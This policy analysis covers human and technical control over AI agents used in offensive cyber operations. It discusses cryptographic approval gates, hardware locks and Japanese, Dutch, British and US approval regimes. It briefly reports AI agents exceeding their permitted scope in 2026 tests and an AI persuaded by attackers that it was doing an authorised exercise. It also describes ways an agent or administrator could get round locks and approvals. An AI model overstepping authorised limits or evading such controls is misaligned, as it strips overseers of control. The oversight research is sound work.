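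A second reviewer helps most if the two make independent mistakes. If each caught 60 per cent of the bad requests, about three of the 20 would get past both. If they always missed the same ones, the eight that one reviewer would miss would still get through, and the unit would have nearly doubled its workload. In Anthropic's test, which paired people with software, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands and the human testers caught only six of them. Two attentive officers might do much better, especially if neither knew the other's decision. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were most likely to change their answers when the adviser was a well-trained human, so knowing that a fellow officer had approved a request could sway the second reviewer more than anything the agent writes.

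With an independent source, the officer doesn't have to rely on what the agent selected. The House bill on autonomous weapons would require such a source for AI-generated targets. For the foreign server, the officer could look up who had registered the address, ask another agency what it knew, or phone the hosting company if secrecy allowed. Kahn and her co-authors cite research finding that design measures work best against automation bias when they encourage independent verification, but nobody seems to have tested this on cyber targets. Secrecy or the one-hour forecast will sometimes make the check impossible, and the officer should then refuse the request unless it meets the conditions for an emergency.

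Planted test requests can show whether the approving officer reads the requests. The unit would occasionally insert a request with a clear defect, such as a target outside the approved list, and record whether the officer refused it. The software must prevent an approved test from running. Anthropic's vendor did this by changing only the text that testers saw, so there was no dangerous command to run.

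A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often an officer catches bad requests. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. With 100 tests, the margin shrinks to about ten percentage points either way. An officer who reviews 40 requests a night, two of them planted, would need 50 nights to reach 100 tests, so the unit could measure a whole shift's catch rate sooner than one officer's. Tests might also keep officers alert by making bad requests less rare, but Anthropic's study measured inattention without trying to reduce it.

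The drop in refusals after 50 requests supports capping how many each reviewer handles per shift, but any specific cap would be a guess because that study wasn't designed to find a safe limit. Fewer requests also don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, a model screened the agent's actions for one group, which cut the requests from 18 to 10, but that group blocked slightly less overreach than the people who saw all 18. However, 18 requests are too few to exhaust anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a night shift.

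A unit that reached its cap might ask for one broad approval in place of 40 narrow ones, so the rule also needs to prevent this. Anthropic found similar behaviour in Claude Code's command-line version, where nearly half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. When the cap is reached, the unit should have to call in another reviewer or leave the remaining attacks unapproved.

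The officer may judge requests better when reviewing a few complete operations instead of many separate commands. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Users must reject some of those plans because they dislike them, not because they see danger. Still, a plan shows the target, methods and intended effect together, as the six-item approval does.

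The right to refuse without penalty is the least studied of these remedies. An officer who refuses a strike an hour before a blackout will face an inquiry in which the agent's correct warning is the main evidence, while one who approves a strike on an innocent company's server abroad may never be questioned about it. Kahn and her co-authors cite psychological research finding that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusal easier. But people may not judge inaction so leniently in a unit that exists to prevent blackouts.

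A unit could make refusal safer by treating it as the default. The officer would have to write a reason for approving but not for refusing. A superior who disagreed could approve the attack, but only under their own name. Refusing one request should also block close variants of it for the rest of the shift, so that the agent can't get approval by asking repeatedly. Supervisors shouldn't set refusal quotas or count refusals against an officer at promotion time. A low refusal rate, whether an officer's or a court's, may mean that the requests were good. Planted test requests are a fairer measure, because the unit knows in advance which ones the officer ought to refuse.

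## Technical locks that block an attack without a valid approval

A technical lock withholds the means of attack until a valid approval arrives. Without one, if the grid agent already holds a login for the foreign server, only its obedience prevents an attack after an officer refuses its request. Instructions alone are not enough, because AI agents from several laboratories acted outside their permitted scope during tests in 2026. The United States has used such locks on nuclear weapons since the early 1960s.

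### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. The United States adopted PALs after a congressional committee inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe. In Germany and Turkey, the inspectors saw allied aircraft on the runway, loaded with working American bombs and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if he suddenly took off, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the tour, told the sentry to shoot the bomb.

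In today's terms the sentry was on the loop, meaning he could try to stop an attack but nobody needed his approval to start one. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy halted the spread of the weapons to allies, and engineers at Sandia began an urgent programme to develop coded locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The military eventually accepted PALs because the locks let it scatter weapons in a crisis to protect them from attack without losing control of them.

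Early PALs took a four-digit code, which allows only 10,000 combinations. Later ones took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. But designers worried more that a thief would bypass the lock than guess the code, because a skilled thief could have wired around the first PALs. They moved the switch deep inside the weapon and added a mechanism that, if anyone tampers with the weapon, damages it so badly that it has to go back to the factory. Similarly, nobody should be able to forge an approval for an AI agent's attack, and the agent should have no way to attack without going through the lock.

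PALs work alongside the two-person rule, under which no individual can arm a nuclear weapon alone. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, two different codes must be entered at the same time or close together. The rule protects against one person who is disloyal, unstable or deceived, but not against two people who believe the same false order.

PALs also can't stop a president who wants to attack, because they only prevent use without the president's authority. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, defines unilateral authority as meaning that an order needs no one else's consent and nobody has a formal veto. If a president ordered a preemptive nuclear strike because of a mistaken warning, the crews would receive the codes and the locks would open.

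For a long time the US Navy's weapons at sea had no PALs, partly because a submarine can't always receive a message. Instead, the crew followed a procedure that required several keys and involved most people on board. The Navy later added a coded control system. An AI agent inside a network with no outside connection can't receive a message either, and it has no crew to carry out such a procedure.

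### A signed approval for the foreign server

Suppose the grid unit already has a working login for the foreign server from an earlier espionage operation. A separate program, called the gate here, holds the login and controls the agent's only route to the server. The agent itself doesn't have the login.

At 02:05 the agent submits a request with the terms of the narrow approval described earlier: target, effect, methods, period and stopping conditions. The request also includes a serial number and the server's fingerprint, a short code derived from the cryptographic key that many servers use to identify themselves. An internet address alone wouldn't reliably identify the target, because a hosting company can give the address to another customer.

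The commander reviews the request and signs it with a hardware token, a small device that stores a secret key and doesn't let it be copied out. The token calculates a digital signature from the exact text, so if someone changes "six hours" to "sixty hours", the signature no longer matches. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use the key to forge one. The token needs its own display, because an intruder who controlled the commander's computer could otherwise show one request on the screen and send another to the token.

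For more serious operations, a second person signs with another token. Kang and colleagues require two approvals before a defensive agent takes high-impact actions, such as those affecting customer-facing systems, and disabling someone else's server deserves at least as much caution.

The gate then checks that:

- the signatures are genuine and the signers still have authority to approve this kind of operation;
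- the agent's commands fit the signed target, effect and methods;
- the time is between 02:00 and 08:00;
- the serial number is new and nobody has withdrawn the approval;
- the server at the address still has the signed fingerprint.

If any check fails, or the gate can't complete it, nothing runs. If all the checks pass, the gate marks the approval as used and releases the login to a relay, which sends the approved commands and closes the connection. The login goes to the relay instead of the agent because the agent could keep a copy and use it after 08:00.

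*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, explains why the program that checks for approval must also control the decryption key or password the action requires. If the program only returns "yes" or "no", other software can ignore the answer and act anyway.

Suppose that at 02:15, after the commander has signed, the hosting company reassigns the server's address to a clinic. The address still matches the approval, but the fingerprint doesn't, so the gate blocks the attack and the agent has to submit a new request.

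A change on the same machine is harder to detect. If its owner starts running the clinic's booking system on it at 02:15, the fingerprint stays the same and every check passes. The approval requires the attack to stop if the server supports a civilian service, but the gate can't apply that condition unless it has information about the clinic. The agent could report what is running on the server, but then the gate would depend on the system it is supposed to restrain. A separate scanner would be safer, although it might detect only the services visible from outside. The commander should therefore sign as close to the time of the attack as possible, and the gate should require a fresh scan.

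The gate also cannot control anything the agent leaves behind. A program the agent installs on the foreign server could keep acting after 08:00 without sending another command through the gate. The approval should forbid such programs, or at least require them to delete themselves at a fixed time. On a network with no outside connection, an expiry time inside the program may be the only lock available.

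Blocking traffic on the grid's own network shouldn't go through the gate, so that a broken gate leaves the grid's defences working.

### Why the check has to sit outside the model

Having the agent check signatures itself, using the commander's public key, would be simpler but riskier. An agent that has accepted a false story about its mission may also accept a false explanation for a missing signature. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers persuaded Claude that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute concludes from this that a safeguard inside a model shares the model's blind spots.

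The gate compares only codes, times and addresses, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. It can also be small enough for engineers to examine completely, unlike a large language model.

The gate can interpret very little of what it controls. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts time limits and barriers for human approval into programmable hardware, but leaves the interpretation of events to software. The hardware applies its rules to the software's labels, so if the software wrongly labels a clinic's server "hostile", the hardware will apply the rule for hostile servers. Oktenli would therefore keep the model's own safeguards as a first layer. A model that recognises patient records and refuses to continue could prevent an attack that the gate would allow.

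Oktenli proposes an authority layer that treats the AI system as a black box and controls only what it may do. A military unit could put this layer around an outside company's model without knowing how the model works. For each proposed action, the system either acts, hands the decision to a human, waits or aborts. The layer also hands decisions to a human when it rates the sensor data as less reliable.

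That last feature would help if intruders fed the agent false traffic, but unlike a simple signature check, it requires someone to measure trust correctly. A unit could combine the two by letting a low trust score block an approved attack, but never letting a high score replace a missing signature.

### A lock that an engineer built and tested

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a lock built for AI accelerators, the circuits that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models. The lock carries out several of the steps above in hardware, though it has nothing to do with cyber weapons. A separate circuit board approves each computing job and seals it cryptographically. A gate on the main chip holds back the whole job until it has checked the seal and confirmed that the approval is unused. Software on the main processor can reach the accelerator only by submitting jobs through this gate.

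El-Hadedy tested the gate by running a small language model 100 times. Each run needed 210 jobs, and the gate released all 21,000. He also submitted 12,600 altered jobs and resubmitted 2,100 jobs that had already run, and the gate released none of them. After each rejection, it accepted the next properly approved job without a restart.

Even with zero failures in 14,700 attempts, the true release rate could be as high as about one in 4,200 for altered jobs and one in 700 for repeated ones, on the usual statistical assumptions. El-Hadedy cautions that these bounds are not a real attacker's chance of success, because his tests covered selected kinds of tampering and were not independent. He also proved mathematically what testing alone could not, that for every possible input the circuitry releases a job only if the cipher, treated as a separate component, signals a valid seal. The gate added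 about ten microseconds to the start of a job.

Another of his experiments shows why the lock must check an approval as a whole. In a software simulation, he made 11,000 combinations, each joining the beginning of one approved job to the end of another. When the simulated lock checked a seal on each instruction separately, it accepted every instruction, and 8,000 of the combinations started a job that nobody had approved, while the others happened to match an approved job. When the lock checked whole jobs, it released nothing.

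The grid unit could have the same problem if it held two valid approvals, one to stop traffic from the foreign server and one to wipe a practice machine. A gate that checked targets and effects separately would find "foreign server" in one approval and "wipe" in the other, so the agent could wipe the foreign server.

A lock for cyber attacks would need some changes to this design. El-Hadedy's gate checks the order of jobs but not the time, so software could hold back an approved job and submit it much later, as long as no newer job had run and the system hadn't restarted. An approval for an attack needs an expiry time and a clock that the agent can't change. The approving board and the gate also share one secret key, so anyone who extracted it from the gate could forge approvals. With digital signatures, the gate would hold only the public key, which can't be used to forge them.

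A cyber attack is also harder to specify in advance. Each of El-Hadedy's jobs consists of 12 instructions that the approving board has beforehand, while an agent breaking into an unfamiliar server chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. The gate could realistically check a complete list of commands for the final step, such as shutting down one program on a server the unit can already enter. For the break-in, it could restrict the address, the tools and the time, but it would have to leave many of the individual commands to the agent. Some of those commands could cause damage, so the gate offers less protection at that stage.

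No human approved the jobs in El-Hadedy's tests. The board had to build and seal them automatically because a single run of a small model needed 210 jobs. The tests therefore support the claim that a gate can enforce an approval, but they do not show whether a person could judge 210 jobs well.

### Legal limits on a chip

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose turning military orders and legal limits into rules that a machine checks before every action. Their "legal interlock" can allow an action, refuse it, send it to a named person or forward it to a central system. If the person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the action they saw. On physical systems, some of the rules would run on a dedicated chip.

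Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone flying through mountains, where it is likely to lose its radio link. Before launch, the operators load the mission's limits onto the chip, which blocks any manoeuvre outside them even when the drone is out of contact. If the commander cancels the mission while the link is down, the cancellation reaches the chip only when the link returns. Until then, the limits set before launch are the only protection, so giving a disconnected system a long-lasting approval is risky even if the chip works perfectly.

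In this design, officers could also delegate only powers they hold, and each further delegation could narrow those powers but never widen them. For a cyber operation, the gate would check every delegation from the defence secretary down to the agent. If the secretary had delegated authority only for temporary effects, the gate would block an order to wipe disks, even if a commander had signed it.

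The design can also require a commander and a legal officer to approve an attack separately. Each officer's system holds part of the credential, and the parts combine only when a set number of officers agree, from two to all of them.

Choosing that number involves a trade-off. If each officer has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time, a rule that needs two particular officers can work 81 per cent of the time. A rule that accepts any two of three can work about 97 per cent of the time. But suppose, as before, that each officer wrongly approves 40 per cent of bad requests and that their mistakes are independent. If all the officers receive every request, the share of bad requests that gets through is:

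- two particular officers: 0.4² = 0.16, or about 3 in 20
- any two of three: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35, or about 7 in 20

One reviewer would approve 8 of the 20, so accepting approval from any two of three officers loses most of the benefit of a second signature. The unit could keep the benefit by treating one refusal as final and asking the third officer only when one of the first two can't be reached.

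None of this has been proven in practice yet. Blycha and colleagues describe the system's main safety properties as design claims that still need a formal specification and a model of possible attackers. They are running simulations to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the system, but haven't published the results. A later paper will cover autonomous weapons. Two companies have applied for patents on the design, so its promoters may have a financial interest in it.

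### Other designs and how far they have got

Oktenli's layer is more than a sketch, but there is little independent evidence for it. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, Oktenli lists 13 of his own simulations and asks to test the approach on physical systems. The *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, which its developers describe as implemented, is an experimental platform for studying how a vehicle's authority should change when its sensors become unreliable. Both projects address unreliable vehicle sensors, which are only part of the problem of authorising an attack.

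*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), by Mazzocchetti of the company SPQR Technologies, presents an architecture that makes compliance with legal and policy limits a condition for running an agent. The framework by Kang and colleagues, which has not been implemented, usefully requires that the operator have at least two independent ways to stop an agent and that stopping it reduce its powers. If the only stop command travelled through the gate, a fault in the gate could leave a relay running with no way to stop it.

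Commercial products already provide some of these controls. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that the chip company NVIDIA announced in September 2026, which confines each agent to an isolated environment and uses separate hardware to monitor it. NVIDIA says the hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave. This could stop the grid agent from entering a neighbouring network, but the system's owner still decides which networks are allowed. The platform doesn't verify that an authorised officer approved an attack on a particular server.

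Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete procedure, from a human signature to the release of a login, on an offensive cyber operation. The individual parts are standard technology, and banks and software companies have used hardware tokens and signed instructions for years. Whether a unit under pressure would keep using all the parts together is untested.

### Who can remove the lock

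A state that installs a lock also controls it and can weaken it. For a time, the secret unlock code at American missile silos was 00000000. The lock worked, but it could stop only someone who didn't know the code, and the military had chosen one that anybody could remember.

Building the lock into hardware makes it harder for an agent or an intruder to remove, but not for the owner. El-Hadedy's results hold only if untrusted software can't reset or reconfigure the chip. A reset erases the key and the record of used approvals, so anyone who could reset the chip and load a new key could approve whatever they liked. In a government system, some administrator will be able to do this.

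*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special chips in drones and other military systems might one day verify what limits those systems have. It acknowledges that preventing anyone from swapping out the chips when a conflict begins is very difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that tamper protection probably can't be trusted without some inspections. A lock can therefore protect a state from a faulty agent, an intruder or a disobedient officer, but it can't protect anyone else from a government that has decided to attack without the lock.

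Copying is a bigger problem for cyber weapons than for nuclear ones. A PAL is inside the bomb, and a thief who copies the drawings still has no plutonium. A copy of attack software is a complete weapon, and it can run on a laptop that has no gate. The unit can keep its tools encrypted and allow them to run only on machines behind the gate, but the people who wrote them may be able to write them again. An officer might also be able to use an AI model instead of those tools, given how cheaply models completed AISI's hardest test. A supplier can refuse access to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to a copy that runs elsewhere.

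The gate can still protect what is specific to an operation: the login for the foreign server, the route into its network and the unit's access to other systems. An officer who took only the attack software would have to find a new way in, which makes an unapproved attack slower and riskier but doesn't prevent it.

A more ambitious idea is to lock the computing power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would run a job only with a valid signature from a verifier. It rates the idea as moderately feasible and two to five years away, or 2027 at the earliest. The verifier might need extensive access to the algorithms, and a cyber unit would be reluctant to show outsiders its attack methods. Chips without the lock would also remain in use for years. The approach suits large data centres better than an agent running on a few rented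 machines.

Even when every attack goes through the gate, a valid signature proves only that someone used a key. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system would record an approval given without thought but wouldn't prevent it. A PIN makes a stolen token harder to use but doesn't stop an officer from signing without reading. If both officers leave their tokens in the same drawer with the PINs attached, one person can satisfy the two-person rule alone, and the log would still show two signatures.

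The easiest way to defeat the lock may be to change its settings, such as the number of signatures, the longest permitted period or the list of approved signers. An administrator could change "two signatures" to "one", or "six hours" to "thirty days", and the lock, working as designed, would then accept approvals it would previously have refused. Kang and colleagues let each operator choose the thresholds in their framework. That makes sense for organisations defending their own networks, because their needs differ, but a unit that attacks other people's networks shouldn't be free to set its own limits.

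A change that loosens the rules should therefore need at least as many signatures as an attack, including one from outside the unit, and take effect only after several days, while a change that tightens them can take effect at once. The hardware could also enforce a minimum requirement that no software update can lower, such as two signatures for any operation abroad. Replacing that hardware would at least take longer and involve more people than editing a file.

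The delay is a problem in an emergency such as the attack on the transformer. If the gate has no emergency procedure, the unit will eventually ask for a master key, and somebody will keep it where it is easy to find. It is safer to give duty officers their own tokens in advance and have the gate accept them only within the limits of the emergency exception. The unit should regularly test those tokens and a spare gate, because officers who have seen the lock fail in a drill will look for a way around it.

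## Prior approval by judges, commissions and legislatures

A technical lock accepts any signature on its list, so if the list contains only the grid unit's own officers, the unit still decides whether its evidence justifies an attack. A prior approval rule requires a body outside the unit to consent before the operation starts. Japan introduced such a rule in October 2026 for operations that disable attackers' servers. The Netherlands and Britain have had independent approval of intelligence hacking for years, while the United States mostly informs its legislature afterwards.

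### What an outside approver changes

The grid unit's commander, like the duty officer, has more to fear from a blackout at home than from a mistaken strike on a clinic's server abroad. An outside commission has less to lose from a blackout, so it has less reason to accept doubtful evidence. If it handles requests from several units, it can also notice that the intrusions one unit calls imminent rarely happen.

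Much of the benefit of prior approval may come before the commission reads anything, because a commander who has to explain the evidence to a stranger may see its gaps and drop the request. This effect is hard to prove because nobody can count the requests that commanders decided not to make.

The main drawback of prior approval is the time it takes. Suppose the agent predicts an intrusion within the hour, takes ten minutes to prepare the request, and the commander takes twenty minutes to review it. The commission then has at most half an hour to assemble, read and decide, possibly in the middle of the night. Each extra reader could also leak the operation. A commission that knows only what the unit tells it may repeat the unit's mistakes, while the commander checks less carefully because someone else will check again.

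### Japan's commission

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence legislation on 16 May 2025. The legislation lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, break into servers used for cyberattacks and neutralise them. The military's powers took effect on 1 October 2026 and those of the police were due to follow by November, according to @IT's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program* describes the aim as stopping major attacks preemptively.

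*サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), from Japan's national cybersecurity office (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室), describes the procedure. The operator logs in to the server remotely, for instance through a flaw in its software, and looks for attack programs. The operator then stops or deletes them, or changes the settings so that the attackers can't get back in. Although the law doesn't aim to destroy the server, the procedure is still an offensive cyber operation and is close to what the grid unit's commander wants to do.

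If the grid were Japanese, the request could take either of two routes. On the police route, only officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may act. They must have found traffic known or suspected to be part of an attack, and there must be an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the server's administrator to deal with the problem or deal with it themselves. Unless they have good reason to think the server is in Japan, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law allows the operation. The officers must also get approval from an independent commission before they act.

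On the military route, the prime minister first has to order the Self-Defense Forces to act. The prime minister can give this order only if there is a highly organised and planned attack from abroad on an important computer, such as one belonging to the government or a critical infrastructure company. There must also be a special need for the military, for example because only it has the necessary skills or information. The unit then works jointly with the police, consults the foreign minister and applies to the commission for approval through the defence minister. Personnel who guard the computers of the Self-Defense Forces or of US forces in Japan can act in an emergency without the prime minister's order, but they need the same approval.

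The prime minister can give the order only when an attack "has been carried out", so a forecast would not be enough. An intrusion that had not yet caused a blackout might be enough, because the order is meant to prevent the disruption that would follow. This is close to the safer emergency rule proposed earlier, which requires that the attack has already begun. The police power has a lower threshold, since suspicious traffic can be enough.

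Prior approval therefore covers some military operations, which is unusual, but it may not cover all of them. The national security strategy behind the law describes active cyber defence as a response to attacks that fall short of an armed attack, so the commission may have no role in a war.

The prime minister appoints the commission's chair and four members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Jiji Press reports that the government established the commission in April 2026. It also approves the collection of communications data without users' consent, and must grant such requests without delay when they are justified. The cybersecurity office's explanation does not give a deadline in hours for decisions on neutralising a server, or state what test the commission applies. Presumably the commission checks whether the statutory conditions are met.

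When there is no time to obtain approval, the officers may act first and then promptly notify the commission, which can issue recommendations. The explanation mentions no such exception for consulting the foreign minister, so somebody would still have to contact the foreign ministry even if an intrusion were forecast within the hour.

This emergency route is the weakest part of the Japanese system. The police can use the power only when the need is urgent, so every case that reaches the commission is already an emergency. The safeguard therefore depends on separating "urgent" cases from those "too urgent to ask", and the people who want to act make that judgement first. If the police disable a server by mistake, a later recommendation can't restore it, although it can improve the next operation.

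The law gives the Diet a way to check whether officers are routinely using the exception to prior approval. The commission must report how many requests it received, how many it approved and how many emergency notifications it got, with separate figures for the police and the military, and must summarise its recommendations. The lower house added this list while amending the bill. If a future report showed 30 approvals and 70 emergency notifications, officers would have acted without prior approval 70 per cent of the time. No such figures exist yet, so nobody can say how strict the commission is.

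The explanation doesn't mention AI agents. Under the police route, the power belongs to designated officers, so an agent could act only as their tool. But the explanation doesn't specify how many servers one approval may cover. If one approval could cover many, an agent could act on all of them.

### Dutch and British approval of hacking

The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services normally need two approvals before they hack. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, the service first asks its minister for permission (the defence minister, for the military service). A three-member review board, the TIB, then decides whether the minister's permission is lawful. At least two of its members must have been judges. The board considers whether the hacking is necessary and proportionate, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the service has targeted it as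 narrowly as possible. The permission lapses if the board finds it unlawful. In urgent cases the service can start with the minister's permission alone, and the board reviews it afterwards.

The services complained that this procedure was too rigid for tracking hackers who keep changing servers. A temporary act that took effect in July 2024 covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, and lets the services follow hostile hackers to another machine under the existing permission in more cases. It also moved the assessment of technical risks from the board to a separate oversight committee, the CTIVD, because the services often can't predict those risks before they have seen the target's network. The CTIVD monitors operations while they run and can order the services to stop. Ministers can appeal against decisions of the board and the CTIVD to the country's highest administrative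 court.

The grid agent would face the same problem at 03:00, when the probing resumes from a second server. Live supervision suits an agent that learns about its target during the operation, but no person can follow the agent's steps as it works, so the supervisor may notice a mistake too late.

In Britain, an intelligence agency or the Chief of Defence Intelligence applies to a secretary of state for a warrant to hack, known in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 as an equipment interference warrant. The minister has to conclude that the hacking is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who has held high judicial office, then reviews those conclusions by the standards a court uses to review government decisions. If the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, the minister can ask the head commissioner to reconsider. The warrant normally lasts six months.

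An urgent British warrant takes effect on the minister's decision alone, and a commissioner has three working days after the day of issue to approve or refuse it. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as far as it reasonably can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected. The Japanese commission has less power, because it can only make recommendations.

Both systems exist mainly to control spying. The British warrant permits hacking to obtain information, so it wouldn't fit an operation meant only to disable the foreign server. Under the older Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise the intelligence agencies to act abroad without a judicial commissioner's prior approval. The Dutch board reviews the military intelligence service, but offensive operations by the armed forces need a government mandate instead.

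This limits how far either system can serve as a model for approving attacks. When an urgent hack turns out to be unlawful, deleting the stolen data undoes part of the harm, but there is no similar remedy for a blackout. A review three working days later is therefore a reasonable compromise for copying files but a poor one for shutting down a machine that might belong to a hospital.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

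The Dutch and British bodies publish yearly figures, and both refuse only a small minority of requests. If a commission never refuses a good request, its refusal rate is the share of requests that are bad multiplied by the share of bad requests it catches. A low rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether the commission is a rubber stamp, as critics tend to conclude, or the applications are careful, as governments tend to conclude.

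Suppose two commissions each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 10.

- Commission A receives 12 bad requests and catches 10 of them, or 83 per cent. It approves 2 wrongful attacks.
- Commission B receives 100 bad requests and catches 10 of them, or 10 per cent. It approves 90 wrongful attacks.

Both commissions publish a refusal rate of 1 per cent. Commission A's strict review may have lowered its rate, because units that expect such a review will stop sending weak requests. A high rate can also mislead, for example in a new commission's first year, when applicants are still learning what it requires.

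Other figures would distinguish the two commissions, such as how often each sends a request back with questions or approves it only after narrowing the targets, and how often inspectors later find that an approved server was not what the unit had described. Planted test requests, suggested earlier for officers, would also work for a commission. The Japanese reports will contain counts of requests and approvals, which give the refusal rate, but they aren't required to cover changes to requests or errors found later in approved operations.

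### The United States informs Congress afterwards

American law does not require a body like the Japanese commission to approve military cyber operations. Approval stays within the executive branch, with the president, the defence secretary and their delegates. The same is true of the new programme for private companies, in which officials at the justice and homeland security departments approve each package of operations in writing, according to Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026).

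Section 394, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, requires the defence secretary to brief Congress's defence committees every quarter on the previous quarter's military cyber operations. Section 395, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires written notice to Congress of any "sensitive military cyber operation" no later than 48 hours after it.

An operation is "sensitive" only if the armed forces carry it out and intend an effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or on a country, including that country's forces and proxies. The United States must also either not be in hostilities with the target or not have publicly acknowledged them. The operation must carry a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation, unwanted detection or intelligence loss, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway. Covert action is exempt because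 a separate law requires the executive to report it to the intelligence committees.

The law covers both offensive and "defensive" cyber operations, so the grid unit couldn't avoid it by calling the strike on the server defence. But if criminals ran the server, the law might not apply, because the strike might not be aimed at "a country". Someone inside the executive also decides whether the risk is medium or low. Section 395 doesn't apply in a publicly acknowledged war, but section 396 still requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon.

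Preparation for an attack is another gap in oversight. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of some operations that prepare for a conventional attack, such as gaining access to a network in advance. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but it still depends on an intended effect, and an agent that only gains access may not have caused one yet. The agent may therefore have been inside the network for months by the time Congress hears of an effect.

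After-the-fact notice still gives a commander some reason for care. A secretary who knows that a hostile committee will read about a strike may ask harder questions before it happens. But the notice itself comes too late to stop an attack that disables a clinic's server.

### Notifying a committee within 72 hours

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that a government notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of an autonomous offensive system. The duty would apply to systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each engagement as it happens, and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that the government had established which unit deployed the system and who commanded it, and had assessed proportionality. It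 would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

This duty might not apply to the narrow approval of one server, because a commander has approved that engagement. It would apply to the thirty-day approval of "any system that threatens the grid" if the operation counted as offensive. That division is sensible because only the wide approval lets the agent choose targets.

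The proposal excludes "purely defensive AI tools", but a government may call an operation inside a foreign network defensive, as the United States did in PPD-20. The exclusion should cover only actions on the defender's own network.

Seventy-two hours is also slow for a short attack. Suppose the grid unit's commander signs an approval at 02:00 on Monday and the agent finishes at 08:00. The proposal would require notice by 02:00 on Thursday. Section 395, if it applied, would require it by 08:00 on Wednesday, 18 hours earlier. For the thirty-day approval, however, the committee would be notified sooner under the proposal, on the third day, with 27 days left. Section 395 might not require notice until two days after the whole campaign ended, if the department treated it as one operation.

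Malik and colleagues miss this comparison because they describe American reporting on military cyber operations as a single quarterly briefing and don't discuss section 395. They contrast that briefing with a 48-hour rule for sensitive physical operations, such as raids to capture or kill a particular person, but the 48 hours in that statute, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016), also start after the operation. They propose amending the law on quarterly briefings. It would be simpler to amend section 395 so that its notification period starts when someone signs the approval, at least for AI agents that choose their own targets.

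#### Who could receive the notice

In the proposal, Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the pair of American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations run under intelligence law. The statutes that give committees access to secrets often exclude current operations.

Australian law bars the parliamentary committee from reviewing particular operations, whether past, current or proposed. In Britain, the parliamentary committee may consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation isn't continuing. French law withholds from the parliamentary committee information about current operations and the government's instructions about them, which would include the approval itself. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces'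 cyber units, and India's defence committee has no right to classified briefings.

These classifications are the researchers' own readings of the statutes, and they accept that a specialist might classify Germany differently. As a check, they ran a language model three separate times to classify the same bodies. Its answers matched their detailed scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, but under its classifications, too, just one body qualified. This agreement is weak support because three runs of one model may share the same misreading.

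Canada offers a way around this obstacle by letting its committee review a current operation unless the minister decides that the review would cause harm. The minister must give reasons and can block the review only until the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require immediate notice, so that somebody outside the executive has a record from the start even if the review has to wait. This seems workable for a long campaign, but a six-hour strike would probably end before a review could begin, even if the minister didn't defer it.

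#### Hollow compliance

A government could satisfy the rule with a form marked "proportionality assessed". To prevent this, the committee would have the power to hold closed sessions and question the technical staff who did the review. It could ask whether they had read the approval, which harms they had weighed and who had signed off their work. The argument is that it is harder for several people to keep up a false story through repeated questioning than to write a false form.

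Whether this works depends on how often the committee asks questions. If it receives 200 notices a year, examines 20 at random, and exposes half of the perfunctory reviews among them, it will on average expose 5% of all perfunctory reviews.

- chance that it examines a given notice: 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10
- chance that it exposes a hollow review: 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

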